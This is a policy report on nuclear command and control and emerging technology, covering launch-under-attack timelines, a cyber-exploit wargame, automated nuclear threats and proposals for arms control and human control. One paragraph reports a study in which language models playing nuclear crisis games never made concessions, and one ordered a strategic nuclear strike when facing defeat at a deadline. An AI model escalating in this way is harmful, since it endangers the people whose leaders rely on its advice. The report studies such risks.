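A vulnerable country might plan to launch under attack so that its opponent would gain much less from striking first, but it would have little time to launch. The table shows an illustrative timeline for an intercontinental missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. Real times vary with the missile's path and the country's procedures.

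| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 2 | 28 |
| Radar confirms it, and officers assess the warning | 6 | 22 |
| Officers reach the leaders and brief them | 3 | 19 |
| Leaders decide | 9 | 10 |
| The order goes out, and crews check that it is genuine | 4 | 6 |
| Crews launch, and their missiles get clear of the area | 6 | 0 |

The leaders have nine minutes to decide. The other steps take 21 minutes, so they would have no time if a nearby submarine launched missiles that could arrive in 15. Skipping radar confirmation would cut the other steps to 15 minutes, which still leaves no time for a decision. The country could save more time by letting a local commander or a computer order the launch. Each shortcut removes a point at which someone might notice that the warning was false.

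High alert adds to the danger because people then expect an attack. Trinkunas and Lin retell a case from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signaling that war had begun. An officer realized the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off.

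Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the United States could escape most of this time pressure by giving up its silo-based missiles and retaliating only after nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack. But an attacker now has to use hundreds of warheads against the silos, and would have far fewer targets if the missiles were gone. The United States would also depend more on its submarines, so a breakthrough in finding them would do more harm.

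### How 580 players handled a vulnerable command system

No real crisis has shown how leaders behave when one side can disable the other's NC3. The best substitute is a wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor, Other State, stirs up an uprising in a border region and takes over the region. In the second, Other State invades, starts moving its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

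The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber exploit that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, some learned that Other State had the same kind of exploit against them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither. Each team then chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
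|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half that | Had none | Had none |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Had none | Had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit did. If the four groups were about equal in size, the percentages amount to about nine teams. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had one would be about one in 500, the same as getting heads nine times in a row. But the gap between 21 and 11 percent is only about three teams and could easily be luck.

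These results fit the threshold model. An exploit seems to reduce the downsides of striking first, while a vulnerability does not. In the vulnerability-only group, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

The exploit also encouraged conventional attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote counterforce plans, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on NC3. About half of the 39 combined it with other means, such as air strikes on nuclear forces. A little over 30 percent of the teams that weren't told they had an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many players thought a cyberattack was less likely to cause escalation than other options because it was covert.

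Many vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate through predelegation or automation. One team in the first scenario authorized lower commanders to launch nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State about this policy. If that team had faced a real opponent with an exploit, a cyberattack could have started a nuclear war. In the same scenario, 45 percent of exploit-only teams used their exploits.

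But the game had no live opponent to respond to the teams' moves, so nobody learned whether the threat would have deterred an attack or whether an exploit would have worked. The players ranged from students to senior professionals, and only 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. The game also lasted only three hours, so it couldn't recreate the fear people would feel in a crisis that went on for weeks.

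The researchers chose an unusually powerful exploit so that any effect would be easier to see. They say a real exploit this effective is unlikely unless a country has a highly centralized command system with few backups. If such a severe weakness did not push teams into a first strike, a milder one probably would not either, which strengthens the finding about vulnerability. The finding about exploits is weaker, because leaders with a less reliable exploit might be more cautious.

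AI models have been less willing than human players to back down in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made concessions or withdrew. One model was passive in open-ended games but willing to order a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. Payne's game had live opponents and different rules, so the comparison with human players is loose. Still, the effect of deadlines is a reason to worry about using such models to advise leaders who have nine minutes to decide.

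### Automation as a way to make threats

A government might also automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be disastrous for both sides. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve. Handing a launch decision to a machine could similarly keep a government from backing down.

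*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. In some cases President Putin would decide whether to carry it out, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

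| Effect of automation | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO defied the threat | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat fell | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

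The 2023 survey included a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from the later surveys, which made them a harder test.

The explicit nuclear threats reduced support for defiance even without automation. In the 2023 survey, 54 percent of people supported defying the vague warning, but only 45 percent supported defying an explicit threat. Explicit threats also made people more willing to increase defense spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. A government that won a crisis by making an explicit threat might therefore face a better-armed opponent in the next one.

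The results for the members of Parliament are the most relevant, because politicians would make the decision. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent whether Putin or a machine was in control, yet they were less willing to defy Russia when a machine was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters in that case. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

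The effect would probably be weaker in a real crisis. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on, but in a real crisis outsiders would find it hard to tell a system with a hidden off switch from one without. Soviet leaders also could have announced a fully automatic launch system, but too few of them wanted it.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee retaliation, with automation that a country might use to protect an invasion. An opponent could struggle to tell which purpose a new system served. If both sides automated their threats, one misread radar track could start a war that neither leader could stop in time.

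### Which responses make a crisis safer

Most of the responses in the previous two sections make a deliberate first strike less attractive by raising the loss an attacker should expect. They differ much more in how likely they are to cause a war by mistake.

Concealment and redundant communication links help strategic stability most because they let leaders wait before responding to a doubtful warning. A government can wait if it is confident that its weapons will survive an attack and its orders will still get through. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* similarly argues that forces that can survive an attack protect against war by accident or false alarm as well as against a planned strike.

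Emerging technology can also help with concealment. Trinkunas and Lin compare fooling an opponent's sensors to the tactics of Hong Kong protesters in 2019, who used handheld lasers to dazzle surveillance cameras, and umbrellas and masks to defeat facial recognition. Nelson (2025) also argues in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* that some new military technologies may strengthen defenses or make states less afraid of each other.

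Dispersal is safer when it is routine. Suppose A thinks there is a 1 percent chance that B is about to attack, and knows that B would disperse its launchers first. If B otherwise has them dispersed only 1 percent of the time, seeing them dispersed should raise A's estimate to about 50 percent. If B otherwise has them dispersed 30 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 3 percent. But frequent dispersal also gives A's software more images from which to learn B's hiding places.

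Schneider and colleagues think a more dispersed command network may also make attackers less confident in their exploits, but that doubt may not stop attackers from using them. In the wargame, most teams with an exploit used it even though they had read that nobody knew how long it would last. A defender may therefore have to make its backups visible enough that an opponent cannot easily ignore them.

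Launch under attack, predelegation and automation can reduce the risk of a deliberate strike, but they increase the risk of a mistaken launch. If launch under attack cut the yearly risk of a deliberate strike from 0.1 to 0.05 percent but added a 0.1 percent risk of a mistaken launch, the total would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a country with submarines at sea or well-hidden launchers already has some protection against a deliberate strike, so it benefits less from these measures, and a mistaken launch would do it just as much harm. A small nuclear power that could lose its whole arsenal in one attack has more to gain, so it may be hard to dissuade from adopting them.

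### Building more weapons after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August. It is unclear whether either country has deployed more warheads since the treaty expired.

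Larger equal forces can be harder to disarm, as in Schelling's missile example, so the end of the limits does not automatically make a first strike more tempting. The effect depends on how a country adds warheads. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, it uses two to destroy one when the missile inside carries a single warhead, but two to destroy three when the missile carries three. Loading extra warheads onto existing missiles is probably the quickest way to expand an arsenal, but it makes missiles in silos more attractive targets. Extra warheads on hidden submarines create much less temptation to strike first.

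An arms race among three large nuclear powers is harder to end than one between two. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States and China combined, they could not both succeed unless China had none. For example, if the United States and Russia each had 1,500 warheads and China had 500, the United States would build up to 2,000, Russia would respond by building up to 2,500, and the United States would then want 3,000. A country that wanted only enough surviving warheads to retaliate could stop sooner, as long as its opponents were not getting better at finding and destroying them.

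In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes President Trump saying that morning, "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth." He added that deep cuts would be hard for him to make.

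China has less reason than the United States or Russia to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that the American and Russian stockpiles each exceed 5,000 warheads, far more than China's. A treaty that froze all three arsenals would preserve that gap, and one that set equal ceilings would allow China to keep building for years.

### Whether politics matters more than technology

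Some scholars think this discussion gives technology too much weight. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) criticizes analysts for treating nuclear-armed states as identical and ignoring what each one wants. Kroenig argues that the United States and its allies benefit from the current international order and would use new weapons to defend it, while Russia and China want to change it. On this view, the main danger is that new technology gives Russia or China a conventional advantage over a neighbor, leading to a regional war that turns nuclear.

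Cold War history partly supports this argument. Kroenig cites data showing that Moscow started 13 of the 17 crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. The argument also fits what Trinkunas and Lin call the stability-instability paradox, in which mutual fear of nuclear war makes smaller conflicts seem safer to start. Secure second-strike capabilities on both sides do not prevent a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states, and may make one side more willing to risk it.

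Kroenig also questions the idea that equal forces keep the peace. When two countries are evenly matched, each may think it can win, but they have less reason to fight when one is clearly stronger. But that holds only if both sides can see who is stronger. A secret cyber exploit or better sonar software could give one side an advantage while the other still believed they were equal.

Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for an American attack, even though Kroenig finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new military advantage to attack either country. Their preparations can make a crisis more dangerous whether or not the fear is justified. In the wargame, the players were defending their own territory and most wanted only to restore the previous situation, yet about one team in five used nuclear weapons when they had an exploit and no vulnerability.

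## Agreements and restraints that could protect retaliation

A country can help protect its own or an opponent's ability to retaliate by changing its own forces and war plans, which requires no one else's consent, or by agreeing to limits with its rivals.

| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Could rivals check it? | Who gives something up | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Incidental attacks | Partly | Countries that save money or gain protection by sharing | Planned for some American satellites |
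| Review war plans | Incidental attacks | No | Commanders who lose useful targets | No public sign of one |
| Fail-safe reviews of NC3 | Accidental or unauthorized launch | Only if published | Almost nobody | Advocates want new ones that cover AI |
| Pledge not to attack or hack NC3 | Incidental and deliberate attacks | Bombing yes, hacking mostly no | The side better at attacking NC3 | Not agreed |
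| No high-altitude anti-satellite tests | Loss of warning and communications satellites | Mostly | Countries developing such weapons | Not agreed |
| Crisis communication links | Misread attacks and accidents | Yes, by using them | Almost nobody | US-China memorandum promised in September |
| Limits on interceptors | Missile defense that stops retaliation | Yes | Mainly the United States | Golden Dome going ahead |
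| Limits on surveillance | Tracking of launchers and submarines | Satellites partly, software no | Mainly the United States and China | No known talks |
| Human-control pledges | A launch that no person chose | No | Countries that want automatic retaliation | Several political promises |

### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

If a warning satellite served only nuclear forces, an enemy fighting a conventional war would have little reason to attack it. In the earlier Baltic example, giving American nuclear forces their own warning satellites might cut the chance of a purely conventional attack on those satellites from 10 percent to 1 percent. But if an attack still came, American leaders should put the chance that a nuclear strike was coming at 51 percent instead of 9 percent.

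The main objection to separating nuclear from conventional systems is that it shows an attacker which ones are nuclear. Spreading a nuclear-only network over many small stations would make it harder to destroy, but Schneider considers that the most expensive arrangement. A cheaper compromise is to keep the shared main system and add a nuclear-only backup, so that destroying either one would not cut off the nuclear forces.

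The trade looks better for a country with many communication links than for one with few. It looks worse for missiles than for satellites, because mixing nuclear and conventional missiles gives an attacker more targets to destroy.

The United States is separating nuclear from conventional communications in some ways and connecting them in others. The Evolved Strategic Satcom satellites will take over nuclear communications from the dual-use AEHF satellites, while other new satellites carry protected messages for conventional forces. But bringing in NC3 is one of the five main lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for connecting any sensor to any weapon, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Rivals can see that the satellites are separate, but not whether data from a "nuclear-only" satellite also reaches a missile-defense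 battery.

### Reviewing war plans and nuclear command

Acton considered unilateral steps the most promising when relations are bad, and the simplest is to make military planners aware of incidental attacks. He suggested putting a senior official in charge, such as the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. That official could look for dual-use targets in war plans and require special approval for striking them. The official could also favor new equipment that an enemy would have less reason to attack.

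Such a review can lead to military losses, because a radar that the air force leaves alone may help shoot down its aircraft. Acton points out that NATO could reduce its need to bomb command sites deep inside Russia by stationing more troops in the Baltic states, though Moscow would find the troops provocative. A review also does little to calm the opponent, who cannot see it. It is useful because of what the country then refrains from doing in a war, and because its leaders are slower to assume the worst when their own satellites come under attack.

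A fail-safe review looks for ways a country's own nuclear weapons could go off or be launched by mistake. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

NTI argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that testing can show whether a technology is safe. It wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct a new kind of review that covers AI. To be useful, the review would have to trace AI-generated information that enters NC3 from outside, for example in an intelligence report. It might also find weaknesses that a hacker could use, and fixing them would make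 a launch order more likely to get through.

This is probably the easiest proposal to adopt because it requires no trust, and a country can announce that it has done a review without publishing the findings. But a government might ignore the findings, and nobody outside it would know.

### Promising not to attack or hack nuclear command

Acton also proposed a norm against any cyber interference with command, communications and warning systems. A broader pledge would also cover bombing and jamming. It could be a treaty, a political promise or just a shared expectation.

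Parts of this have precedents. Under a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The lists cover facilities such as reactors and enrichment plants, not command posts. New START barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance, but that ban expired with the treaty.

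A pledge about NC3 would be harder to write because so much of the equipment is dual-use. If it covered every system with a nuclear role, it would put much of an opponent's military communications off limits, and each side could protect more of its conventional forces by giving their systems a small nuclear role. Limiting the pledge to systems with no conventional role would leave out most incidental attacks. A short list of protected systems might work better. Large warning radars and high-orbit warning satellites are few and already known to rivals, so naming them would reveal little. Secret command posts would have to stay off the list, so it would not protect them.

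The bombing of a listed radar would be obvious, but an inspector cannot search a rival's most secret networks for intruders or prove that the rival has no exploit in reserve. Even a discovered intrusion may look like ordinary spying. Acton accepts that a cyber norm would be very challenging to define and implement, but he thinks it is too pessimistic to assume that this would still be true if political conditions improved.

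The risk of getting caught could still deter some cheating. An intrusion with a 20 percent chance of discovery each year would have about a 67 percent chance of being discovered within five years. A government that wanted the access only as a precaution might decide it wasn't worth the risk of a scandal. But a government that saw the access as its best hope of surviving a nuclear war would probably take that risk, so a cyber pledge is least likely to prevent the most dangerous intrusions.

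### Keeping anti-satellite tests out of high orbits

Acton's other cooperative proposal is an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude. The most important warning and communications satellites are in high orbits, and a military would have less confidence in a weapon it had never tested there. All three major powers would benefit, since each has important satellites at those heights. Russia and China would probably give up more weapons development than the United States, because they were ahead when Acton wrote in 2019.

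A ban on anti-satellite tests would be easier to verify than a pledge against cyberattacks. Infrared satellites would detect a missile launch, and radars and telescopes could track the missile as it climbed. Defining a test would be difficult, because a satellite that approaches another to inspect or refuel it makes the same movements as one that approaches to ram it. Jammers, lasers and attacks on ground stations would need separate rules.

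Weapons based in orbit make the problem worse. *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that China tested a weapon in low orbit in October 2026. The weapon was reportedly part of a system that could hit a satellite with a missile or projectile, and the test left no dangerous debris. A ban on high-altitude tests would have allowed this test, and so would the promise the United States made in 2022, which covered only tests that destroy a satellite with a missile launched from Earth. Some of what China learned might still apply to a weapon in a higher orbit.

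The United States disclosed in September 2026 that it had weapons in orbit too. ABC News' *Lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) describes how little countries reveal even about what is already in orbit. A high-altitude limit would therefore be more useful if it also set a minimum distance from other countries' warning satellites, because tracking stations could check that distance.

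### Crisis communication links

A hotline lets one government ask another about an ambiguous event before responding to it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems.

Communication links between governments help most when the caller can offer evidence. A country that has lost control of a rocket can give its launch time and course, and the other side can compare these with its radar data. An assurance without evidence helps much less. Suppose Russia called after attacking American satellites and said it had no plans for a nuclear strike. If it would make that call 90 percent of the time when it had no such plans and 80 percent of the time when it did, the call should lower the American estimate of a coming nuclear strike only from about 9 percent to about 8.

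A message also has to reach the right people. Norway announced its 1995 rocket launch in advance, but the notice never got to the Russian radar crews. A call helps only if the other side takes it, and China's defense minister declined one from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The two countries have since made some progress. After a September 2026 summit in Washington, they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. China's one-page statement gave few details. The AI channel could help if, for example, a military drone malfunctioned near the other side's forces, but neither arrangement restricts any weapon or sensor.

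### Limiting interceptors and surveillance

Limits on interceptors would protect retaliation most directly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned interceptors in space and eventually allowed each side one site with 100 interceptors, which the other side could count by satellite. The United States withdrew in 2002.

A new limit on orbital interceptors could still allow defense against a very small attack. By the earlier rough calculation, about one interceptor in 250 is in range of a given launch site. A cap of 1,000 would therefore put about four in range, enough to engage two missiles at two interceptors per missile. That might stop a single North Korean missile, but most of a dozen surviving Chinese missiles launched together from one area would get through. Rivals would still worry that the United States could quickly add more interceptors, and the United States would have to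 give up much of what it plans for Golden Dome.

Surveillance is much harder to limit. A radar satellite used to search for mobile launchers can also find ships and map floods, and companies own some of the best ones. Even if countries agreed to cap the number of satellites, nobody could check whether analysts were running launcher-tracking software on the images. Treaties that limit launchers also depend on satellites to count them, and New START restricted concealment that would interfere with the counting. One solution is to count launchers at their bases and let countries hide them once they disperse.

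A navy that promised to keep its attack submarines out of an opponent's bastions could not prove that it had complied without revealing where those submarines were. Concealment, which a country can improve on its own, is therefore a more realistic answer to surveillance than a treaty.

### What governments have promised about human control

In a 2022 working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that this was a political declaration about the decision itself and did not restrict other uses of AI in NC3, which both countries have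 been exploring. The 2022 promise is broader because it also covers the information leaders receive.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further and demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. But all the nuclear-weapon states voted against the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

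The United States voted no, despite its own 2022 promise. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation objecting that a related resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI. That objection may explain both votes. The United States seems more willing to promise restraint to one rival than to accept rules from the General Assembly.

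The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that language about Iran was a major reason. The conference also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

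In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In early December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

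Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says governments have fairly easily disavowed algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Verification is a large part of the difficulty. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, but no instrument can show that a launch system still needs a person's approval, and a country could change the software after the inspectors left.

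### Why human control does not protect the weapons

A country could keep a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons and still use AI to destroy a rival's second-strike capability. Such a pledge limits who may decide to use the weapons but not how an attacker finds its targets. Suppose AI software located nearly all of a rival's mobile launchers, predicted where they would go next and assigned a warhead to each. If a president then read a summary and ordered the strike, the attacker would have kept its pledge because a person made the decision.

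The pledge is useful against a different danger, a mistaken launch by the country that makes it. But the countries most afraid of a decapitation strike, such as North Korea, have the most reason to refuse to make it.

### Whether the stronger side would accept limits

A country that leads in AI, satellites or missile defense has a reason to refuse limits on them. Under such limits, the United States would lose some ability to reduce the damage in a nuclear war, while China and Russia would gain safer arsenals. Perry World House adds that countries prefer not to commit to limits while a technology is new.

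The best argument for restraint is that the leading country is also less safe when its rivals are afraid. If American tracking pushed a rival into adopting a policy of launching under attack, and this added a 0.1 percent yearly risk of a mistaken launch at the United States, the added risk over 20 years would be about 2 percent. Giving up some tracking might be worth it if the rival kept its forces off high alert in return. But it may be hard to persuade an American president to give up an existing capability to avoid a risk that nobody can measure.

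Limits on attacks in space have better prospects because the United States depends heavily on satellites. A country that expects to lose its lead also has a reason to agree on rules while it is still ahead.

Perry World House argues that agreements can keep up with AI, despite the common objection that it changes too quickly, because militaries adopt new technology more slowly than laboratories develop it. This is convincing for warning systems, which take years to build and approve, but less so for hacking tools and image-analysis software, which a military can update without replacing any equipment.

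For now, the major powers are mostly discussing whether and how to hold talks. Officials from the five nuclear-armed NPT members met in New York in October 2026, and Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that none of them has described the outcome. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that clear orders from the three leaders to begin expert talks would be a significant result. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with what they had decided.
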